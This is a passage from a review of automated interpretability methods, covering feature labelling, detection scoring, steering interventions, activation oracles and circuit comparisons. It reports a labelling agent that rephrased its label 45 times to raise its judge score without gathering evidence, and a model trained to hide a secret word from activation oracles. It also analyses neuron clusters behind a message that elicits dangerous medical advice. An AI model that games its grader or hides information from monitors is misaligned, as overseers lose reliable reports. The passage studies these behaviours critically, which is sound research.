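The comparison favored the model, though, because the pipeline kept the best-scoring of its 20 descriptions of each supernode, while the expert had no such selection. If a writer's descriptions had normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 would score about 0.79 on average, so selection alone would add about 0.09. How much of the real difference of 0.16 on outputs came from selection depends on how widely the 20 scores varied. On inputs, the model only matched the expert with the help of selection, so its typical description was probably worse than the expert's.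 A fairer test would be to choose the best description on one set of prompts and score it on another.

A second weakness of the output comparison is that Claude Haiku 4.5 both writes the output descriptions and simulates from them, so it may simulate more accurately from its own phrasing than from a person's.

Patel and colleagues adapted detection scoring to supernodes and applied it to 15 Gemma-2-2B graphs that people had annotated. They tested how well the groups hold together and not how well people had named them. For every group, human or automatic, a language model first describes each member feature and then condenses those descriptions into one description of the group. Two tests follow:

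- In feature detection, the judge sees the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and picks the one feature that belongs to the group. Guessing gives 10%.
- In text detection, it sees the group's description and ten texts, and picks the five that activate features in the group. Guessing gives 50%.

On feature detection, the human groups scored 66.6%. The pipeline's groups scored 80.8% when it sorted only the 50 most influential features and 83.1% with the top 100, the two settings in which its groups are closest in size to the human ones. Random groups scored 22.1%. On text detection, the human and pipeline groups scored about the same, with 81.8% for the human groups and 81.7% and 82.1% for the pipeline's. Random groups scored 54.7%.

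The lead on feature detection is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pipeline groups features by reading their descriptions, and feature detection then measures whether those descriptions go together. A person who grouped two features because they have the same function in the graph would lose points if the descriptions sounded different. The descriptions are also imperfect. A model given the evidence for one feature and ten candidate descriptions chose the right one 79.9% of the time.

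The wrong answers in the test also differ between the two conditions, because they come from features in the same graph that belong to no group. People grouped about 34 features per graph and left out hundreds. Some of those probably fit an existing group as well as its members do, which makes the question harder. When the pipeline sorted the whole graph, it grouped about 208 features, so fewer plausible wrong answers remained, and its score rose to 93.4%.

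Text detection avoids the first problem because the judge has to match the description to actual texts. It is therefore the better comparison, and it gives a tie between the human groups and the full pipeline. Their scores stay close when the judge changes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the human groups scored 81.9% and the full pipeline 81.3%, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 they scored 72.0% and 70.9%. However, the judge always has to pick exactly five texts, so a label that is too broad cannot lose points by leading the judge to pick too many.

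### Coherent labels that explain little

Patel and colleagues also tested their pipeline on addition, where earlier work suggested what it should find. Lindsey and colleagues had traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku to two parallel routes, one that computes the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. The supernodes had names such as "plus sign", "year digits" and "digits and currency".

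A language-model judge sorted all 1,885 supernode names by type. It classed 1,228 as naming surface tokens, 542 as describing the promotion of some number, and only 12 as naming anything like an arithmetic mechanism. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The human groups on the 15 reference graphs scored lower on feature detection.

Some of the missing routes may not be the pipeline's fault, because Gemma-2-2B might add differently from Haiku. But a reader would learn very little about how any model adds from the label "digits and currency". Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group of features is coherent, and that a coherent group may still reveal no meaningful structure. For example, features that respond to the digit 4 form a coherent group, and the judge can easily recognise its members.

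Patel and colleagues' search for surprising mechanisms still left much of the work to people. GPT-5.4's scores narrowed the 1,000 Wikipedia graphs to ten, and the researchers found two of these interesting. In one, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the target model predicted "Fork". The graph contained several supernodes about rivers, although the prompt does not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that it was planning ahead. The other graph, for a sentence about an Academy Award, had separate supernodes for competing award categories such as animation and documentary.

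The judge saved people from reading 990 graphs, but eight of the ten it chose did not interest them. Nobody reviewed a sample of the rejected graphs, so the number of good ones it missed is unknown. The judge also worked from the labels, so a graph with an unusual mechanism but dull labels, like those for addition, was unlikely to be selected.

### Letting an agent revise the label

A one-pass label is usually based on a handful of strongly activating texts, so an agent might improve the label by testing and revising it. Two studies have tried this on features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but learn to reproduce their input activations instead of a layer's output.

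Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a multi-agent system called InterpAgent. One of its agents starts from a one-pass label for a feature and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the target model, checks where the label failed, and proposes a revision. In the main experiment it did this up to four times. The system then ranks the original label and the revisions on seven measures and averages the ranks. Five of the measures, including detection F1, depend on a language model or a text-embedding model. The other two compare the feature's activations on the two sets of prompts. The system can also run a steering test, but by default the result does not count towards the ranking.

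One feature was originally labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent found that the feature responds to informal French in such texts, which the original label had missed. All four revised labels mention French and ranked above the original.

The overall results are harder to interpret because each original label competes against four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. A revision came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando treat this as a consistent improvement, but the Gemini and Claude results are close to chance, and the Claude figure is based on only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first 36.6% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance,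 which suggests that the typical revision was worse than the original.

Revision may still be useful, since the French example looks like a real correction, but a win rate against several rivals doesn't measure how often such corrections occur. Comparing the original with only the final revision, on prompts that neither had influenced, would give a clearer answer.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared average scores. They began with Delphi, an open-source library that writes labels in one pass, and checked its labels for 50 features of Gemma-2-2B by hand. By their criteria, 19 labels failed. Seven did not capture the feature's activity accurately enough, seven described the input when the feature was mainly about the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

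They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could look at weaker activations, write test sentences, try to disprove its own hypothesis and steer the feature. They compared it on 27 features with Delphi and with human experts who had similar tools. The scores are averages of the results from detection, an embedding-based test, and fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

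| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one pass | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent's labels cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature and scored no better than the one-pass labels. The experts' labels scored much lower than both. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%. For another feature, an expert wrote that the feature predicts a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%, while a description of the input scored 85.5%.

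Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts' labels are better and that the test penalises them. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top ones, and these weaker activations tend to be messier, so an accurate label needs qualifications that are hard for the judge to apply. This explanation is plausible for the two examples but less certain for all 27 features, because the experts wrote their labels to meet criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne had set. A stronger judge than Haiku might also apply qualified labels better.

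The agent's behaviour supports Parkhamchuk and Payne's suspicion of the scores. While working on one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times, trying to raise its score by 2%, without gathering more evidence. It rarely used steering, since the results did not help its score. As they adjusted its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. An agent that can see its score will tend to write whatever the judge scores highly, so the ability to run experiments helps only if labels that reflect the results score higher.

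### High scores on untrained models

If a high score meant that researchers had found part of a learned computation, a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random parameters. Some had every parameter replaced by random numbers, one kept the original word embeddings, and one was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

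Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored visibly higher. Heap and colleagues point out that earlier work on one-layer models had also found a clear difference, so the scores seem to distinguish trained from random models less well as model size increases.

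A random model can score well because it still processes the same word consistently. If "Texas" always enters as the same list of numbers, random layers will turn it into other numbers that are still fairly characteristic of "Texas". An autoencoder can pick these out, and the label "the word Texas" will then be correct, even though the random model can't produce the name of the state's capital when asked.

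Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activate each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas features in the random versions responded to only one or a few words in every layer. Heap and colleagues therefore object to average scores, which give an abstract feature and a single-word detector the same credit. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from a randomised model.

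Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but left the target model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines where each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction each feature writes. In their best-known variant, the decoder directions are initially random and must stay close to their starting values. Labels for this variant's features scored 0.88 on detection, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The variant also did about as well as the ordinary autoencoder on a test that edits the target model's answers.

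This result is less damaging for labels than it sounds. "Close" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a quite different, learned direction. The encoder was also free to learn where each feature is active, which is what a detection score depends on. The variant with a random encoder is more relevant, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, and Heap and colleagues also worked with autoencoders, so neither study gives a figure for the features in attribution graphs. Both still show that a score needs a stronger baseline than chance, since even a random model can beat chance.

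### Where a feature is active and what it does

If the texts where the feature is inactive include close alternatives, a good detection score shows that the label describes where the feature is active, at least on texts like those in the test. An explanation of a circuit needs labels that do this. For example, if a "Texas" feature is said to carry the name of the state in the Dallas prompt but is just as active on Ohio, the claim is doubtful even before anyone runs an intervention. Scoring also takes little compute, so it can screen out bad labels in bulk, as the poor results for random groups show.

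In a transcoder, W_enc and b_enc determine where a feature is active, whereas its effect on later layers depends on its column in W_dec. Reversing the sign of that column would make a feature that raised the logit of "Austin" lower it instead, but the feature would still be active on exactly the same texts. A judge that sorts those texts would therefore give the label the same score whether the feature helped the answer, hurt it or had no effect.

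The output scores of Arora and colleagues are a partial exception, because their simulator predicts how much a group of neurons adds to each candidate answer. But the simulator predicts attribution scores, which can differ from the effect of ablating the neurons. In the toy model where feature A suppresses feature B, a simulator given a perfect description of A's output would predict an attribution score of 6, although removing A lowers the logit by only 2.

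## Labels tested by intervening on the model

If a group of features represents "Texas" in the Dallas prompt, suppressing it and activating a "Minnesota" group should make the model name Minnesota's capital. Three of the pipelines come with tests of this kind. In most of these tests the model behaved roughly as expected from the labels, but in a few it did the opposite.

### Swapping one entity for another

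Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B to test the groups that their rules produce. The largest set has one prompt for each US state, asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city. To swap Indiana for Minnesota, they run the Indiana prompt, suppress the features grouped under Indiana's city, state and capital, and amplify the corresponding features from the Minnesota graph. By default, they scale the suppressed features by −2 and the amplified ones by 20. Attention can still change, so the graph alone does not determine the result. A swap succeeds if the new capital appears in the model's short continuation. The 50 states give 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs.

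The researchers used two controls. The random control has the same number of features in each layer as the labeled set, drawn from outside all the relevant groups. The influence control adds features from most to least influential in the graph until their total influence matches that of the labeled features. The researchers also applied the pipeline, without adjusting it, to questions about who wrote a book, who founded a company and what a painter's first name was.

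| Domain | Pairs | Labeled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labeled groups win by a wide margin except on paintings. The influence control covered only 56 of the painting pairs. On those, the labeled groups scored 16.1% and the control scored 7.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Birardi and Paulo suspect that painters' first names are poor targets because names like "Claude" and "Pablo" have many associations outside painting.

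These results are good evidence that the groups contain features specific to the right entity, but weaker evidence that this way of grouping is the best one. The random features come from outside the relevant groups, so the comparison mostly tests whether features about Minnesota promote Minnesota's capital better than features about something else. A simple alternative that requires no labels would be to amplify every feature that is active on the Minnesota prompt but not on the Indiana one. Birardi and Paulo acknowledge that they did not compare their groups with those of any other method.

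Their results also show that removing the original answer is weak evidence for the labels. At the default settings, interventions on labeled features removed it in 92.8% of the state swaps, but interventions on random features did so in 83.4%. On books, random features removed it more often than labeled ones, at 88.1% against 64.4%. Disturbing enough of the network will usually remove an answer, whatever the disturbed features represent. Producing a particular new answer is much harder, so it is stronger evidence for the labels.

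A swap can count as a success without cleanly replacing the old answer. In a clean replacement, the new answer's logit rises at the first generated position and the old answer's falls below it. With the best choice of features, 34.9% of the state pairs fit this pattern, and 80% of those counted as successes. These clean successes made up about 28% of all pairs and less than half of the successful swaps. In one painting swap that counted as a success, the probability of "Claude" never rose above about 6%, and "Georges", the original painter's name, remained more likely.

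Some failed interventions show what is wrong with a label. Birardi and Paulo amplified the "company" features for Oculus to change the model's answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of Oculus. The model gave a probability of about 55% to "Rift", the name of the Oculus headset, and almost none to "Palmer", the founder's first name. They conclude that these features represent the product. In another case, features grouped under Kansas made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

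### What the search adds to the success rate

In the 72.8% figure, a pair counts as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried the city, state and capital features separately, two at a time and all together, seven combinations in all. Where the default strength failed, they tried others between 0.1 and 20.

| Domain | All fields, default strength | Search over strengths | Search over fields | Both searches |
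|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.4% | 43.1% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 6.7% | 15.6% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 25.8% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 11.1% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

The choice of fields accounts for most of the improvement, and someone who fixed that choice in advance would still get part of the improvement. Using the state and capital features for every pair gives a success rate of 43.6%, and using the book and author features gives 66.7% on books. Adding the character's features to those of the book and author lowers the rate to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that input features encode what the model reads, while the others encode what it should produce. If they are right, the difference between the groups is real, and amplifying all of them would give a misleadingly poor result.

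The rest of the improvement comes from picking the best combination for each pair after seeing the outcome. Both controls included a search over strengths, and the random control also had three draws per pair, but neither included a choice of fields. The fairest comparison for the states is therefore 43.1% against 0.7%, which both include a search over strengths.

At the default strength, 4.6% of the individual random runs succeeded, so taking the best of three runs should give a rate above 4.6%, but the reported rate is 0.7%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the successful runs all fell on different pairs, they would cover 3 × 4.6 = 13.8% of the pairs, still far below the labeled groups.

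Most of the steering strengths that worked were near 2.4 or 6.9, well below the default of 20. At 20, the model sometimes began its output with a fragment of computer code and never recovered. Birardi and Paulo tried strengths of 50 to 200 on 80 near misses and turned none of them into successes. A single failed steering experiment is weak evidence against a label, because the same features might have worked at a third of the strength.

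### Automatic and human labels for Dallas

The Dallas graph is the only one in this collection with a public human annotation, so it allows a direct comparison of automatic and human groups. Birardi and Paulo used the other 49 states as sources and tried to make the model answer "Austin" each time. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human groups, and at most 6 with the most influential features.

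Another control succeeded in none of the cases. The main text calls it random, but an appendix describes it as the human annotator's features with their labels shuffled. If the appendix is right, this is the most informative control in the paper, because it used the same features and the same search over fields and strengths as the human groups, and differed only in which features were assigned to which labels.

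The near tie between automatic and human labels is less conclusive than it looks, because the source features always came from the automatic pipeline and the human labels affected only which features were amplified. The human groups also needed far fewer features, about 4 per intervention compared with 97, and usually worked at a lower strength. On this graph, the person's small set was nearly as effective as the pipeline's large one.

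An earlier version of the experiment also gave the most influential features the automatic labels, so that the search could leave some of those features out. With 21, 100 and 200 features, that version succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the source states. Without labels, the same sets of features succeeded for 6%, 12% and 2%. Birardi and Paulo discarded the earlier version as unfair because it used their labels, but its results suggest that the labels are useful for identifying which features to leave out.

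### Finding the state between the city and the capital

Patel and colleagues tested whether their pipeline finds a step that the prompt leaves out. They wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, 50 about US states and 50 about countries, and checked whether the annotated graph had a supernode for the unnamed state or country, such as Germany for "The capital of the country containing Munich is".

The pipeline found the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 prompts. In two of the other three, relevant features were present but the pipeline did not group them into a supernode. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such features, so no annotator could have found the step there.

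Patel and colleagues counted a step as found if its name matched the name of a supernode, and checked the matches by hand. A match doesn't show that the name fits the features, because GPT-5 mini could have worked out the name from the prompt. They therefore steered the supernodes. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered the prompt correctly.

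Doubling is the more informative half of this check because intervening on random features easily destroys an answer. If doubling a group raises the right answer even where the model had preferred a wrong one, the group probably carries information about the right state. But Patel and colleagues show the results only as a plot, without stating the average effects, and they do not mention a random control. They also used constrained patching, so the results may overstate the groups' effect when the rest of the network can respond.

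All 100 prompts used a type of question for which earlier work had found an intermediate step. The test therefore measures how often the pipeline misses a step that is there, not how often it reports one that plays no part in the answer. For example, a model that had memorised the answer might still have active Texas features, which the pipeline could report as a step.

The result may also depend on the kind of features used. When Patel and colleagues repeated the annotation with the target model's own neurons, the pipeline put 21.6% of the neurons into supernodes, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For the prompt about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" supernode.

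### Removing one cluster at a time

Arora and colleagues tested their clusters on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by setting all the neurons in one cluster to zero and recording the next-token probabilities. On the Dallas question, the model normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability.

| Cluster set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1%, "Atlanta" 11.8% |
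| "capital city first token" | "Texas" 93.4%, "Oklahoma" 3.2% |
| "capital city initiation" | "Austin" 87.9%, "Texas" 9.3% |

The result for "capital city first token" is the most convincing. Without this cluster, the model gives the state instead of its capital, as if it had completed the first step and skipped the second. Random damage would be unlikely to have this effect. It also recurs on other prompts: without the cluster, the model answers "California" at 87.1% where the capital is Sacramento, and "Georgia" at 96.5% where it is Atlanta. (On the Atlanta prompt, "Georgia" was probably the favourite already.)

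The effect of removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster also fits its label, since the model's output becomes uncertain about which state the question is about. But "Austin" remains the most likely answer, so the cluster cannot be the model's only source of information about the state. If the labels described a complete chain of reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin, we would expect the probability of "Austin" to drop more.

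### Five clusters behind harmful medical advice

The same paper applies the method to a case where nobody had already worked out the circuit. Earlier work had found a message about leftover pills that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice, and had produced about 150 variants with success rates between 0% and 88.5%. Arora and colleagues traced all the variants, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters and labeled them. For each cluster, they computed the correlation across the variants between its attribution and how often the variant produced harmful advice.

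They then steered each cluster on the original message, setting it to zero or doubling it, and generated 50 replies each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it was coherent, so the outcome still depends on a language model's judgment, but of the replies rather than the labels. Without steering, 28% of the replies were harmful and 5% were incoherent. The earlier work, which used a different judge, had reported 5.5% harmful replies for this message, so comparisons are of little use unless the judge is the same.

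| Cluster | Correlation with harm | Expected effect of zeroing | Harmful when zeroed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | More harm | 88% | 20% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | +0.71 | Less harm | 12% | 90% |
| "urgent medication reminders" | −0.41 | More harm | 0% | 52% |
| "medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | More harm | 0% | 38% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | +0.24 | Less harm | 56% | 38% |

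The expected effects in the table follow from the correlations. If harmful advice is rarer on variants where a cluster contributes strongly, removing the cluster should make such advice more common.

"Pills safety redirect" behaves as both its label and its correlation suggest. The cluster responds to the word "pills" and seems to steer the model towards a safe reply. Without it, 88% of replies are harmful. "Ridiculous-to-introductory" behaves as its correlation suggests, though nothing in its label relates to harm. For each cluster, only one direction of intervention has a clear effect. The drop in harmful replies from 28% to 20% when "pills safety redirect" is doubled is within sampling error, and the drop to 12% when "ridiculous-to-introductory" is set to zero is borderline.

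Intervening on the cluster labeled "urgent medication reminders" has the opposite effect from the one its correlation suggests, in both directions. Arora and colleagues found that zeroing it prevents harmful replies, and they suggest that it controls instruction-following in general. The label is also inconsistent, since the same cluster is called "medical pronouns" in the paper's text.

They do not discuss the other two clusters, so this is an interpretation of their numbers, not one of their findings. The label "medication safety deflection" suggests that the cluster protects the user, so removing it should have made harmful replies more common, but they disappeared. The label "unsafe pill advice framing" suggests that the cluster encourages harmful replies, but removing it doubled their share from 28% to 56%. In both cases the correlation agreed with the label, so someone who used one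 to check the other would have become more confident in the wrong prediction.

There are several possible explanations, and the labels may not be to blame:

- Zeroing a whole cluster at every token position may put the model into a state that it never reaches in ordinary use. The coherence ratings are a partial check. With "medication safety deflection" at zero, no reply was incoherent, so any disruption left the text fluent. With "unsafe pill advice framing" at zero, 12% were incoherent, compared with 5% normally.
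- A cluster may have a general role that its label misses. "Medication safety deflection" has much the same profile as "urgent medication reminders", with no harmful or incoherent replies at zero and more harmful ones when doubled. It may also help the model follow instructions, in which case removing it would stop the model from going along with the message. This fits "unsafe pill advice framing" less well, because its removal made the model more compliant.
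- The differences may be sampling error. Going from 14 harmful replies in 50 to none would happen by chance about 4 times in 100,000, so this is an unlikely explanation for "medication safety deflection". It is more plausible for "unsafe pill advice framing". With 20 clusters and two settings each, there was roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one gap as large as 28 points even if steering had no effect at all.

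The labels and the experiment also measure different things, since the pipeline derives its labels from effects on the first token of the reply and the judge reads the whole reply. A cluster could make a cautious opening word more likely and still contribute to dangerous advice two sentences later. Another weakness of the correlations is that changing a message's wording changes the activity of many clusters at once. "Medication safety deflection" might just tend to be active on the same variants as "pills safety redirect", which has the protective effect.

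Testing more replies, intermediate strengths and random clusters of the same size would help decide between these explanations. So far, two of the five clusters support the pipeline's account. An auditor who removed "medication safety deflection" to expose the model's unsafe behaviour would have found none.

### When a trained reader misses what a probe finds

Some systems, such as activation oracles, don't use the graph or its labels. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which the experimenter inserts into the oracle's input. Researchers can compare the oracle's answers with the output of a linear probe trained to recognise a particular concept. Like an intervention, a probe gives a number that doesn't depend on a language model's interpretation.

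In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of the open model Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with secret words such as "moon" and "flag". They compared oracles built on the original model with oracles built on a version that had learned to hide a word. Building the oracle on a word-hiding version reportedly cut its exact recovery of the hidden concepts from 94% to 35%, while linear probes stayed above 98%. The failure was specific to the concept, and the word could still be decoded from inside the oracle that failed to name it.

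The two percentages measure different skills, because a probe only has to tell apart the words it was trained on, while an oracle has to name the word without a fixed list. Like the logit lens, a probe also can't show that the target model uses the information. But if the probe finds the word and the oracle doesn't, the oracle missed information that was in the activations, so its answer of "nothing hidden here" reflects its own limits more than the contents of the target model.

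*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when pressed for specifics. Correct answers need checking too, because many of the oracles' apparent successes could have come from paraphrasing the text near the activation, which requires no insight into the model's deeper state.

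### Errors that only an intervention exposes

Testing a label on activating texts cannot reveal whether it has the wrong sign, such as when it says a cluster suppresses an output that the cluster promotes. The error can also be hard to detect by intervention if the experimenter records only probabilities. On the Dallas question, removing Arora and colleagues' cluster "not[southern capitals]" raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%, as the label suggests. On the question about Atlanta, also a southern capital, the probability of "Atlanta" was 26.6% with the same cluster removed. The paper does not list the probability with nothing removed, but it is probably 33% to 34%, where five other ablations leave it, so removing the cluster probably lowered it, contrary to the label.

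The sign may still be right, even though the probability of "Atlanta" fell. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so an answer can lose probability while its logit rises, if a competitor's logit rises more. "Georgia" rose to 72.3% in the same experiment, which could have pushed "Atlanta" down. The change in the logit of "Atlanta" would show whether the sign is wrong.

A separate problem is that a label doesn't show how large a cluster's effect is. Of the 25 clusters that Arora and colleagues removed on the Dallas question, 21 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than two percentage points. One of these was "not[southern capitals]", which the paper highlights as a notable result that fits its description. Percentage points understate effects near 100%, so log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), give a fairer comparison. Removing "not[southern capitals]" changes the log-odds of "Austin"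 by 0.8, while removing "Dallas Texas" changes them by 3.2 in the other direction. The smaller effect is worth reporting, but presenting the two clusters as equally important would mislead readers.

A small effect can also mean that other components have compensated. On the question whose answer is Sacramento, removing the cluster "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, probably down from about 94%. Removing its counterpart, "Dallas Texas", lowered "Austin" by 44 points, a difference that readers could not predict from the two labels. The model may hardly use the Los Angeles cluster, neurons too weak to enter the graph may carry the same information, or other neurons may have become active once the cluster was removed.

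To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to remove the cluster together with its suspected substitutes. In the toy model, the full effect of feature A appears only if the experimenter also holds B at zero. The published results for the capitals questions remove only one cluster at a time, so they can't show whether the Los Angeles cluster is unimportant or just replaceable. An agent that ran the same single ablation couldn't tell either, so it would be wrong to drop the cluster from its explanation on that evidence alone.

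## Comparison with circuits that people have explained

Before an intervention can refute a label, someone has to work out what the label predicts. It takes less work to give a pipeline a circuit that researchers have already explained and compare its explanation with theirs. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent and the one-shot baseline this way on six circuits from earlier papers. Both systems did fairly well, but there are several reasons to interpret that result cautiously.

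### Six circuits with known explanations

| Task | What the target model has to do | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Name the person who receives the drink | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
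| Acronyms | Continue "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" with "O" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Give the colour of one of three objects listed earlier | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

In each case, the earlier researchers had sorted the components into groups and described what each group does. They explained how GPT-2 Small handles the prompt in which John gives Mary a drink as follows. Two previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the position after it. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads and four induction heads detect that the name has already appeared. Four "S-inhibition" heads use this information to keep later heads from attending to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the end of the sentence. Two negative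 name-mover heads lower the scores of the names they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

The systems received the list of components, so the test covers describing and grouping them but not finding them. They also received the token position at which each component matters, and the grouping step handled each position separately. This makes grouping easier. The 18 heads in GPT-2 Small work at only three positions, and grouping them by position alone would put 10 of the 18 in the correct group.

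### Scoring an explanation against the published one

The judge is OpenAI's GPT-5. It receives one explanation from the system, along with the published descriptions of all the groups in that circuit, and picks the description that fits best. It may pick the same description for several explanations. Haklay and colleagues compute three measures:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of individual components whose explanation the judge matches to the right published group.
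- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the descriptions of the system's clusters.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions and compares only the groupings. An algorithm pairs the system's clusters with the published groups, one to one, so that as many components as possible fall in matching pairs. The score is the share of components that do.

For m clusters K₁ to K_m, the second measure is

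accuracy = (1/m) × Σⱼ (correct components in Kⱼ / all components in Kⱼ),

where a component is correct if the judge matched its cluster to the group that the component belongs to.

Suppose the published groups are movers A, B and C, inhibitors D and E, and a single previous-token head F. An agent forms the clusters {A, B}, {C, D, E} and {F}, but misdescribes F. The judge matches the first description to the movers, the second to the inhibitors and the third to the movers. Cluster functionality accuracy is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 0.56. The best pairing of clusters with groups places 5 of the 6 heads correctly (2 + 2 + 1), so component assignment accuracy is 0.83. The agent grouped the heads well, but cluster functionality accuracy gives every cluster the same weight, so the error about F alone lowers it by 0.33.

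The judge must choose one of the published descriptions, so an explanation only has to be closer to the right one than to the others. This matching cannot check much of the agent's final hypothesis for layer 9, head 9 (written 9.9), one of the name movers. The agent wrote that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name, which agrees with the published role. It also wrote that the head does not respond to non-human entities such as companies, that it carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, and that its specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". The claim about identity is hard to reconcile with the published explanation, in which the head copies the name itself. A judge with six descriptions to choose from would probably still pick "name mover", and the other claims would not affect the score.

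The groups also differ greatly in size. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads are "value fetchers", which retrieve the object in the box. A system that gave this description to every head would score 62.5% on the first measure without distinguishing between them.

### More autonomy, similar scores

Haklay and colleagues plot the accuracies, averaged over their repeated runs, but don't list the values. They report that both systems are competitive with the human explanations but usually don't match them perfectly, and that the agent does about as well as the one-shot baseline. The agent could run experiments, and it made 6,382 tool calls in total, an average of 14.2 each time it analysed a component, but this brought no consistent gain on these measures.

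One possible reason is that the fixed bundle of evidence already contained what the systems needed. In the first results, head 9.9 put 81% of its attention on "Joseph" when Gregory was the giver, and 87% on "Ryan" when Kenneth was the giver. The logit lens showed the head promoting the same names, often with a probability above 0.9. After seeing this pattern on ten prompts, a model can write that the head copies the recipient's name without running another experiment.

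The judge also could not reward the agent for testing heads on its own prompts, because the published descriptions mostly cover the original task. If an agent discovers where a head's behaviour breaks down, that true finding about the target model earns its explanation no extra credit and may make the explanation harder to match to the published description.

Because of the tie, this comparison is not evidence that agents explain circuits better, though it doesn't show that experimenting is useless either. Parkhamchuk and Payne got a similar result on feature labels, where their agent with tools did not beat one-pass labelling. The GPT-5 judge scores only the final explanation, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a careful series of experiments that leads to the same explanation. Finding out whether the agent's experiments were worth running would require evaluating the experiments themselves.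 *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an automated evaluator for interpretability research that examines code and data as well as the written report. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

### When the published explanation is doubtful

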